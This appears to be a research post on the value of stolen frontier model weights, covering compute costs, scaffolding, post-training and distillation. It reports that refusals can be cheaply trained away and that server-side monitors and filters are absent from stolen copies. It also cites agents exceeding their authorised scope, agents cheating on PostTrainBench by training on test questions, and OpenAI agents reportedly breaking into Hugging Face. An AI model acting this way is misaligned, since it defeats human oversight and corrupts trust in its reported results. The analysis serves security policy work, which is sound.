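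The next step is about money. Theft saves the thief the cost of developing the model, $R$, but not the cost of running it, $I$:

$$\text{share of the total cost avoided} = \frac{R}{R+I}$$

If training a model and running it take equal computing, as OpenAI's division of its computing suggests, a thief who served as many users as OpenAI would avoid half the total. In Ord's scenario, training stays at about the level of GPT-5 while the computing used per answer grows 100-fold, so the thief would avoid only 1/101 of the total, or about 1%. A developer or a thief with a fixed number of chips could also run only 1% as many copies of the model.

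The conclusion depends heavily on scale. Under the formula, a thief who served a thousandth as many requests would still avoid 91% of the total cost after the 100-fold rise. Ord's argument therefore applies to thieves who want to compete with the developer, and he himself limits it to operation "at scale".

The thief's costs should be compared with those of running a free open-weight model, which is usually the thief's real alternative, rather than with the developer's costs. An open-weight model needs chips too, so its running costs are a reason to prefer it only if it does more with the same chips, and often it does less. Lautier reports that Mistral Large 4 scores within a point of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on an index of coding tasks, while using 47% fewer tokens per task on average. Good weights can therefore save computing. If a stolen model solved the same problems with half the tokens,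 a country short of chips would gain more from the theft than a country with plenty.

Ord makes an exception for misuse that needs only a few hard answers, such as information that would help someone get chemical or biological weapons. At Mistral's price, an answer of 100,000 tokens costs 21 cents, and one that uses 100 times more inference costs $21. Ord mentions that someone might use 100,000 times more inference on a few important tasks. That would cost $21,000 per answer, a modest sum for a state or a well-funded group. The gains from more inference would probably level off before the cost became prohibitive. The exception also weakens the case for stealing the very best model, because Ord argues that extra inference lets more models reach a dangerous level, and some of those are free to download.

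Falling prices weaken the rest of his argument. RAND's 2024 estimate was half a cent per thousand tokens, or $5 per million, while Mistral now charges $2.10 per million for output from a much more capable model. In Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*, Chinese technology analyst Chen Jing says that prices for access to models have fallen by about 90% worldwide, though he credits Chinese developers with this and the newspaper belongs to the Chinese state. Bills have not shrunk, because people use so many more tokens. China's daily use was 140 trillion tokens in March 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, and an official spoke of several hundred trillion in July.

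The supply of chips is growing fast enough to absorb much of a 100-fold increase. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit performance grew only 2.6-fold. At 4.6-fold a year, capacity would grow 100-fold in about three years. Epoch AI expects slower growth, partly because the move to Nvidia's Blackwell generation was an unusually large step. At 3.3-fold a year, 100-fold growth would take nearly four years.

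But a thief needs the new chips to benefit from this. Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the world's agent capacity by mid-2026, and American rules bar their sale to China. Ord's argument therefore applies best to the case that Western governments worry about most, a Chinese effort to use a stolen model across a whole economy.

### How much computing China has

China received less than 10% of the AI computing power supplied worldwide between 2022 and June 2026, and the United States received about 72%. Epoch AI estimated these shares from customs and production data, according to the investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips, but they were weaker on average.

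Estimates of China's total AI computing power agree more closely than one might expect from such poor data. Aqib Zakaria added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented capacity in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague who hadn't seen his result estimated demand from China's AI industry and got 2.8 million, though according to the article this involved more guesswork and both estimates could be wrong. China's official figure for the end of September 2026 is 2,592 exaflops (billions of billions of operations per second), according to *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа. That equals 2.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations and half as many if it refers to 8-bit ones, but the newspaper doesn't specify which.

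Other published figures measure different things. A Chinese academician estimates that China has 21% of global computing capacity of all kinds, against 46% for the United States. According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), the 16-fold American lead that 80,000 Hours reports comes from an Institute for Progress analysis of computing for training.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's computing power, with a possible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

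Chinese-made chips are catching up with Nvidia's in number. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments fell 44% to 678,000, according to figures from the market research firm IDC in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. The Chinese chips' performance is a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

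The shortage is worst in fast memory, which determines how large a model a chip can hold and how fast the model can run. Only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year contain Chinese-made memory, according to 80,000 Hours, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic, so a Huawei chip with slow memory could run fewer agents than its rating suggests, even after engineers had rewritten the serving software for it.

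If the chips performed like H200s, 10,000 agents would occupy 0.05% of a fleet of 2.7 million H100-equivalents with short contexts and 0.27% with long ones. China has 52 computing centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each, so a single centre might be enough for all 10,000 agents. A tenth of the fleet could run nearly two million agents with short contexts or about 370,000 with long ones. If the stolen model were ten times as demanding as Mistral Large 4, those numbers would fall to roughly 200,000 and 37,000, and Ord's 100-fold increase in inference would reduce them further to roughly 2,000 and 370.

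Chinese companies already use these chips to train and serve their own models. Unless the government found more, every chip it gave to a stolen model would come from DeepSeek, Alibaba or another domestic developer. At that scale, the theft would be worthwhile only if the stolen model did more valuable work with the chips than those companies would have.

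## System prompts, tools and scaffolding

Besides chips and weights, each of the 10,000 agents in those estimates would need scaffolding, the software that runs the programs the agent calls. Researchers also refer to this software as a harness.

The simplest part of a scaffold is the system prompt. For an agent, it explains how to work, for example by telling the model to run the tests before it finishes, and it comes with a description of each tool. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured these instructions in three coding agents. They take 16,600 tokens, or about 12,000 words, in Anthropic's Claude Code, 7,000 in the open-source program OpenCode, and only 800 in another free program, mini-SWE-agent.

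### One coding task, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a calendar program that shows 29 days in February 1900. The scaffold sends the model the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's request. The model writes a short plan and a request to search the program's files for "February". The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the conversation. The model then requests one of the files and finds a rule that makes every fourth year a leap year. It changes the rule to exclude years divisible by 100 and requests a test run. The test for the year 2000 fails because years divisible by 400 are leap years. The model uses the error message to correct the rule and runs the tests again. They pass, so it writes a message to the user instead of another tool request, and the scaffold stops.

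The model remembers nothing from one step to the next, so the scaffold sends the whole conversation every time. If the fixed instructions take $P$ tokens and each step adds $h$ more, the total input over $n$ steps is

$$nP + h\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. The KV cache reduces the computation needed for rereading, but a long job eventually exceeds the model's context limit. Some scaffolds then delete the oldest messages, while others use compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. mini-SWE-agent does neither and stops the job.

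Most of the ability in this example comes from the weights. The scaffold contains nothing about leap years, and the model learned in post-training to search before editing and to try again after a failed test. But a model's performance can also depend on the scaffold it was trained in. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 percentage points when run in another. Models without this training varied far less. A thief who runs stolen weights in a scaffold the model wasn't trained in could have the same problem.

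### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

The most striking evidence that scaffolding matters comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract games whose rules and goal the player has to discover. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives results for OpenAI's flagship model in two harnesses. The costs in the table are rounded.

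| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The best scores in the two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is almost as large when both use maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

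The harnesses differ in what they let the model remember. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how limited memory affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead, as it does in its own products and in training. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's reasoning and uses compaction.

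A bad scaffold can therefore hide much of what a model can do, but improving the scaffold doesn't make up for weaker weights. With similar memory, Sol scored 38.3% and Astra at least 96.7%. The scores come from different sets of games, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

A thief could probably reproduce both the retained reasoning and the summaries. Customers of OpenAI's service never see the raw reasoning, so they depend on OpenAI's server to keep it. Someone who runs the weights has the reasoning as ordinary tokens and only needs to leave it in the conversation. The model can also write its own summaries. The thief may not know which old reasoning the developer removed during training, but could try the few plausible rules. OpenAI spells out the rule for gpt-oss.

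Strands Agents, the maker of an open-source agent toolkit, claims its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score on the same benchmark from 30.16% to 99.95%. The figure promotes the company's own toolkit, but if it holds up, outsiders can match a developer's context management without access to its code.

ARC-AGI-3 is also an unusually hard test of memory. A player who forgets a rule has to use more actions to rediscover it. A coding agent, by contrast, saves its progress in files, so it can reread its changes and rerun the tests. ARC Prize notes that its games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike much real work.

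The way a harness manages context can strongly affect coding performance when context is short. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens of context and compared two versions of one harness on 169 software repairs. One version kept the full conversation and produced 43 complete solutions. The other produced 72; it shortened old tool results as the context filled up and stepped in when the model repeated itself or stalled. Large models now accept far longer texts, so this matters mainly to a thief whose chips have little memory left for the KV cache.

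### Replacing the developer's scaffold

With enough memory, a very simple scaffold does well at coding. The core of mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of Python. It gives the model one tool, a command line, and runs a loop that executes each command and returns the result. According to its project page, it scores over 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. When SWE-bench compares the models themselves, it runs them all in mini-SWE-agent.

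METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, checked whether the developers' own products do better than its general-purpose scaffolds (METR 2026). It measured the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model completes it half the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop of action and result. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe. In Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy, several copies of the model propose actions, other copies rate the proposals, and the scaffold carries out the best one.

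When METR resampled the results to estimate their uncertainty, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed its preliminary result. The test may have been a little unfair to Claude Code and Codex, which their makers designed to work with a human user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although the test had no user.

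Liu and Han got a similar result with newer models. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as repeating a run with nothing changed. Changing the model altered 26%.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 longer repairs. The table combines results from both papers. Scores are comparable only within a row, and the DeepSeek row averages two runs.

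| Model | Tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 391 | 95.1% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 445 | 83.4% | 81.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 445 | 78.2% | 79.3% | 70.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 642 | not tested | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 642 | not tested | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 642 | not tested | 89.9% | 91.6% |

The first row is closest to a thief's situation because it tests a leading closed model with both its developer's scaffold and free ones. Claude Code's lead of about two points was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it had no lead on the 45 hardest tasks.

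Some models do work poorly with particular programs. Qwen3.8-27B lost eight or nine points in OpenCode, probably because OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue when an answer reaches the length limit. Answers reached the limit in 34 attempts, and 33 of those attempts failed. Inkling scored only 84.1% in a third public program, Pi. But a thief can try several programs, and a cut-off answer is much easier to spot in the logs than a wrong rule for encoding position.

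Across all their runs, Dan and colleagues found that the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. These shares probably understate how much the scaffold and model matter, because most of the models solved over 90% of the tasks, so their success rates could differ only slightly.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found a much larger effect outside coding. GAIA asks general questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between the best and worst of three scaffolds, excluding runs spoiled by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. GPT-5.5's gap was only six points.

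Starace had also switched off the models' reasoning to save money, and the simplest scaffold had different tools from the other two. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan first may partly replace that reasoning, which a thief would have no reason to switch off. Even if scaffolding accounts for all 28 points, it doesn't give the developer much protection, because Starace is an independent researcher and built the better scaffolds with Inspect, a free framework from the UK AI Security Institute. He notes that METR had earlier spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models, which suggests how much effort a thief might need.

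For closed models, all these comparisons ran through the developer's service, which already applied the right chat template and inference settings. A thief would have to connect a public scaffold to a private serving system, and doing this badly can lower performance more than choosing the wrong scaffold. Liu and Han cite one agent program that scored 19.1% on a coding benchmark with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

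### Tokens per solved task

The scaffold often affects cost more than it affects success. Dan and colleagues report that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han found that GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per attempt in Claude Code as in OpenCode, without a detectable gain in solved tasks.

A short system prompt doesn't guarantee low token use. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. With the same $h$ for both, the formula above gives mini-SWE-agent the larger total input once each step adds more than about 360 tokens. In the actual runs, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens with this model.

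The waste hardly matters with only a few agents, but a government running thousands on scarce chips would have good reason to tune the scaffold to the stolen model.

### The exposure of Claude Code

Much of the software that a thief would need is already public, including the scaffolds OpenCode, mini-SWE-agent, Pi, Goose and OpenHands. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared OpenCode, Goose and OpenHands and found that each had its own typical failures, which recurred across both models tested. For example, OpenCode tended to get stuck in idle loops, while OpenHands tended to run out of turns. DeepSeek has also published a scaffold, and Liu and Han found that it did about as well with DeepSeek's model as the other three they tested. Some developers also publish the system prompts of their chat products.

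Anthropic accidentally made its coding scaffold, Claude Code, public on 31 March 2026. Version 2.1.88 included a source map, a debugging file that links a finished program to its original code. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic confirms it leaked 512,000 lines of Claude Code source code*, the file pointed to an archive in Anthropic's online storage. The archive held nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code (The Hacker News, 2026), including the agent's architecture, its connections to tools and its execution logic (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Expert Insights' *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source In npm Release Mistake* (2026) also lists system prompts and switches for unreleased features among the leaked material.

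The security researcher Chaofan Shou pointed out the file on X, and a complete copy appeared on GitHub shortly afterwards, according to heise online's *Claude Code unintentionally open source* (2026). *Inside Claude Code* reports that users had made more than 40,000 copies by the time Anthropic removed the package. Anthropic sent takedown notices. Within hours, a developer named Sigrid Jin had used an AI tool to rebuild the core in Python and published the result, according to Shrivastava's *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again*. The leak was the second of its kind in about a year. Anthropic blamed human error and said no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved.

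Claude Code runs on the customer's computer and sends requests to Anthropic's models, so its source contains no weights. Someone who had stolen Claude's weights would now also have the scaffold Anthropic built for the model. The scaffold is probably less useful than its half a million lines of code might suggest. When Liu and Han removed Claude Code's editing tools, its command line, or used a release from a year earlier, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on the 45 hardest tasks. The prompts and tool descriptions may be the most useful part, because they show which formats Claude was probably trained on.

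### Software that a thief would leave out

Some of the developer's software restricts the model. Monitoring systems look for misuse across many conversations, and filters block certain outputs. Both run on the developer's servers, so a thief's copy works without them, and only the refusals trained into the weights remain. This makes the stolen copy more useful than the original to someone planning a cyberattack.

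The same safeguards can also keep an agent within its instructions. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their authorised scope. Without the safeguards used in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A thief running a model like Sol might find its agents breaking into systems nobody had told them to touch, which is a serious problem if the thief wants to keep the stolen model secret.

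## Post-training: what the weights already carry and what they do not

A model's weights contain the habits it learned in post-training, such as trying again after a failed test, so a thief who copies the version on sale gets those habits too. But developers also save copies, called checkpoints, throughout training, and an early checkpoint may hardly be able to answer a question.

### Base and finished checkpoints

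Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned only to continue text. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (Z.ai outside China), shows how much work can follow. After pre-training the model on 27 trillion tokens, Zhipu ran a middle phase of training that raised the context length from 4,000 tokens to 200,000. Zhipu then trained the model to imitate examples, followed by three stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, work as an agent and general behaviour. It also used earlier versions of the model as teachers so that new skills didn't displace old ones.

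A thief who copied the model before the middle phase could give it only about 3,000 words at a time. A copy made just before the agent stage would presumably reason well but do badly on long jobs with tools.

*TrainExplorer* (2026) includes scores for a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, before and after its developer's post-training. The last column of the table gives the scores after an AI agent, GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's Codex, post-trained the same base model.

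| Test (scores in %) | Base model | Developer's finished model | Base model post-trained by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA) | 4.9 | 33.3 | 30.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 21.1 | 82.2 | 75.0 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 6.1 | 70.1 | 56.1 |
| Tool requests (BFCL) | 0.0 | 84.0 | 93.5 |
| Open-ended writing (Arena-Hard) | 0.4 | 49.2 | 13.6 |
| Weighted average of seven tests | 4.5 | 44.8 | 36.5 |

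GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. A score of 4.9% means the base model mostly failed to give a usable answer, so the score is weak evidence of how much science it had learned. Part of post-training is teaching a model to use what it learned in pretraining.

In *PostTrainBench* (2026), the agent closed 79% of the gap in the average score. The benchmark allows ten hours on one H100 chip, which costs $30 at $3 an hour. That may understate the cost of the missing work, because the agent knew which tests it was training for. On open-ended writing, where training for the test helps less, it closed only 27% of the gap.

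Post-training can make a large difference even between two finished frontier models. Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every improvement to post-training. The score rose from 4.6 to 28.3 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a set of long command-line tasks, and from 46.2 to 66.9 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test. These are the company's own results, from the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*.

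### What it would take to redo the work

Reinforcement learning needs practice environments, which are tasks with an automatic way to mark the result. An environment might contain a faulty program and a set of tests. In a common method, the model tries the same task several times, each attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$ (1 if the tests pass, 0 if they don't), and the training software compares each reward with the average for the group:

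$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. The two successes get $A = 0.75$ and the six failures get $-0.25$. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every $A$ is zero and the model learns nothing. A base model therefore usually needs examples to imitate first, and the developer needs a large supply of tasks that are hard for the model but not impossible.

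Designing environments like these takes skilled people. For GLM-5.3, Zhipu moved to tasks that resemble "real units of expert work" and modelled them on how engineers and researchers work, according to a company statement quoted by Constellation Research, a technology research firm. A thief with only the base model would have to build such tasks or already have some.

The GLM-5 report lists about 185 authors. The list includes the people who did the pre-training but may omit contractors who wrote or checked data, so the number is only a rough guide to the staff needed.

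The best published figure for the cost of computing is an assumption in an OpenAI paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The paper assumes an adversary who could not build a model like gpt-oss-120b but could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on chip time to train it further. At $3 per chip-hour, $1 million rents a thousand chips for two weeks. This adversary starts from a finished model, so a thief who had only the base of a larger model would probably spend more.

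Post-training a stolen frontier base model would plausibly take dozens of specialists, several months and millions or tens of millions of dollars. Few criminal groups could manage that. A rival developer already has the staff and training environments, and could put the model through its own post-training. A less capable thief could train the stolen model on answers from an open-weight model, but this would make it behave more like that weaker model.

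### Removing refusals

A finished checkpoint also carries the refusals that its developer trained into it, but these offer little protection once someone else has the weights. A team led by the University of Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI found that it could remove the safeguards from all 21 leading open-weight models it tested, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also says that people who run a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists manipulative prompts.

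The cost of weakening a model's refusals is small. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic published an evaluation of GLM-5.3 in which it did this. According to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, the work took about 2,200 chip-hours and $4,400. The refusal rate fell to 2% or 3% on two standard sets of harmful requests and to 12% on a third. The model did as well as before on science questions and lost only a few per cent on some tests of hacking ability.

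GLM-5.3's safeguards may have been easier to defeat than those of other models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques defeated them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and that the same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu. Some of Claude's protections also run on Anthropic's servers, so a thief who took only the weights would not have them.

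OpenAI's study is better evidence about a stolen American model, because OpenAI had trained gpt-oss with its latest safety methods. In it, Wallace and colleagues still needed only mild tuning to bring refusals of unsafe requests close to zero, and the model kept its general ability on tests such as GPQA.

They then used OpenAI's own training system to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. Its scores on many biology tests rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It beat o3, a stronger closed OpenAI model, on only one of OpenAI's biology tests, by one point, and did worse on the rest. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored three to five points above DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025),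 the company's safety advisers concluded that in both fields the modified model fell short of "High" capability, the company's threshold for significantly increasing existing risks of severe harm.

Removing refusals from gpt-oss was cheap and worked almost completely, while expensive specialist training left it below a model that OpenAI itself rated as less than High. These results are reassuring about gpt-oss but not about the theft of a flagship model. The researchers had expected no dramatic gains because gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. A stolen flagship would have too, but it would start from a much higher level. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could already build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, so a thief with its weights would not need to train it to do so.

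Refusals also block legitimate work. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on Claude models wrongly flagged the investigation as an attack, and Hugging Face staff used open-weight models instead.

### Getting the full ability out

Even with refusals gone, a thief can get much less from a model than its developer does. Drawing out a model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation, depends partly on knowing which settings to use. Zhipu ran GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench 3.0 with maximum reasoning effort, 400,000 tokens of context and up to 600 turns and ten hours per task. A thief who stopped an agent after an hour might conclude that the model couldn't do the task.

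In Zhipu's results on ExploitGym, a test with 869 hacking tasks, GLM-5.3 completed more tasks with more time alone. It completed 105 with two hours for each task and 130 with six, so someone who used the shorter limit would miss 19% of the tasks the model could complete in six hours.

Whether a thief ends up using such settings depends partly on the developer's defaults. GLM-5.3 uses its highest reasoning effort unless the user asks for less, so even a careless user gets it. gpt-oss defaults to medium, so the same user would not get its highest effort. GLM-5.3's chat template also keeps old reasoning by default, which suits agents better than chat, so Zhipu advises users on its page to change that setting for conversation.

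Wallace and colleagues had several copies of gpt-oss answer the same biology questions and took the most common answer, but this did not improve the results. They also briefly tried additional scaffolding in hacking tests, and it helped very little. So a thief with the right template, the highest effort setting and plenty of time would probably have most of the ability of a heavily post-trained model.

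Abilities that nobody thinks to test are harder to draw out. Even GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, says the model's hacking ability grew faster than expected as the company scaled up post-training, which it noticed because it ran several hacking benchmarks on each version. A developer's internal evaluations show what the model can do and under which conditions, and a thief without them has to rediscover this.

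### Do the weights show how to build the next model?

A thief who wants to build a successor needs to know which data the developer used and in what order, how it set the learning rate, how it rewarded the model, and which ideas it tried and abandoned. The weights are the combined result of these choices, but very different choices could lead to similar weights, and the weights file contains no record of failed experiments.

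In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, the blogger Dave Banerjee concludes that stealing weights "reveals the model architecture but not much else" to someone doing AI research. He makes an exception for a model that has learned its developer's secrets, for instance because the company trained it on internal documents. A thief could then get those secrets by asking the model. A reader replied that current models probably weren't trained on these secrets, but that a thief might be able to recover some of the training data from the weights. Banerjee describes his post as hastily written, and neither he nor the reader cites an experiment.

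Barbero and colleagues got OLMo 2 to reproduce many of its own post-training examples, so a thief could probably recover some of a stolen model's examples too. This would work less well for reinforcement learning. The model may reproduce the wording of a training task, but the tests that grade its answers are often not included in its input, so it can't reproduce those tests.

Banerjee's conclusion is roughly right about the recipe, but it leaves out most of the ways the weights could help someone build a model even without revealing how the original was made.

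#### Distillation with the full probabilities

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Someone who uses the teacher through a public service mostly sees only the tokens it chose. Someone who has its weights sees the probability it gave to every token in the table, and can train the student to reduce the difference at each position:

$$D = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

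Here $p(v)$ is the probability that the teacher gives to token $v$, and $q(v)$ is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives "normal" a 60% probability of being the next word, "positive" 20% and "unclear" 5%. A single written answer shows only one word. The thief can get the exact 5% from one calculation, while a customer who sees only written answers would need roughly 475 samples of the next word to estimate it to within about one percentage point.

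With a vocabulary the size of Llama 3's, storing all of the teacher's probabilities takes 257 kilobytes per token, so the thief would normally run both models together or keep only the highest values. The student also needs the same token vocabulary as the teacher, or the thief needs some way to match the two vocabularies. A thief can see any private reasoning that the developer's service hides, and can have the teacher score the student's own text to find where it goes wrong.

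A student model rarely exceeds its teacher by much, so distillation alone doesn't produce a successor. But it can produce a smaller model that keeps much of the original's ability. For a country short of fast memory, making one might be the most useful thing to do with a stolen model.

#### Further training

A thief can also continue training the stolen model, much as Zhipu built GLM-5.3 from the base of its own GLM-5.2. The thief then pays only for the training that follows pre-training.

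The thief would also need the optimizer state to resume pre-training exactly where the developer stopped. This is a record of recent changes to the weights, commonly two extra numbers for each weight. Developers save it in training checkpoints, but a server that answers users doesn't need it. A thief without it can start a new record, though this causes some disruption early in training.

Each stolen model gives this advantage only once. If the developer then pre-trains a better base model, the thief must steal again or learn how to make one.

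#### The model as a researcher

Banerjee sees the most value in an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. His example is a future model that makes its developer's research five times as fast. He thinks a country that stole the model could use it the same way and would then find it far easier to overtake the leader.

In published tests, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered most of what the developer's post-training had added to Qwen3-4B, and agents sometimes beat the developer on a narrow target. In *PostTrainBench*, GPT-5.1 Codex Max post-trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on tool requests, while Google's official version scored 67%. But some agents cheated by training on the test questions or submitting a finished model they had downloaded, so a thief who relied on such an agent would have to check its work. Training a model of four billion weights for a known test also falls far short of designing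 a frontier model.

Free models offer some of the same help. Zhipu reports that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, scored 39.8 on PostTrainBench, up from 31.7 for GLM-5.2. The theft adds only the help the stolen model gives beyond what free models offer.

A thief would also get less than the full benefit of a fivefold speed-up. If the thief spends half of its research time waiting for chips to finish experiments, and the model speeds up only the other half, the total speed-up is $1/(0.5+0.5/5)$, or about 1.7. The original developer has the same model, usually more chips, and a head start in using it. Theft could stop the gap from widening, but the thief would need some further advantage to overtake the developer.

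### What the recipe is worth

RAND treats the knowledge that weights do not contain as a separate asset. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) defines algorithmic insights as new techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, including ways to train a model, improve it after training and run it efficiently. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's report on weights, is also an author.

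Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years out of date needs eight times as much computing as the leader for the same result. Stolen insights could remove that disadvantage for every later model. The eight-month figure is an average over many published models, and RAND doesn't try to estimate what any particular secret is worth.

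DeepSeek's accounts show how much of the cost of a model can lie in finding the recipe. The company reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, excluding earlier research and trial runs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that it had spent well over $500 million on hardware. That hardware also served other purposes, so the cost of the research can't be calculated from these two figures. But someone who knew the recipe could have skipped many of the trials.

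RAND distinguishes between stealing weights, which gives a thief a capability to use immediately, and stealing insights, which gives them the capacity to build. The distinction is useful, although a thief who has to reconstruct the architecture or repair an inference engine can't use the weights immediately. RAND's example of an insight is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A thief who had learned of this method before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards. That training would have required chips, data and engineers, but an intelligence service with none of these could pass the method to a company that had them.

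Insights are harder to guard than a weight file, because researchers carry the important ideas in their heads, discuss them in messages and write them into code on many machines. Experts at a 20-person RAND workshop said a major idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. They rated spying through people as highly feasible even for weak attackers.

This supports Banerjee's remark that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the secrets too. But stealing weights and stealing secrets require different access. An intruder on a server that answers users might copy a finished model and its serving code without reaching the training recipe, while a researcher who changes employers could take the recipe and none of the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that some insights give an advantage for only weeks, because other researchers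 soon find them independently, while other insights could stay valuable for years.

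## What outsiders needed when model weights got out

Outsiders have had to supply a model's missing parts after several leaks and after developers released weights before code. None of these cases involved a leading closed model, but they show which parts people replaced in a day and which delayed them for weeks.

### LLaMA and miqu, two leaks of familiar designs

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. A week later, on 3 March, someone posted a download link for the weights on the anonymous message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that someone also asked Meta to add the link to LLaMA's official code page. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called the leak the first public one of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

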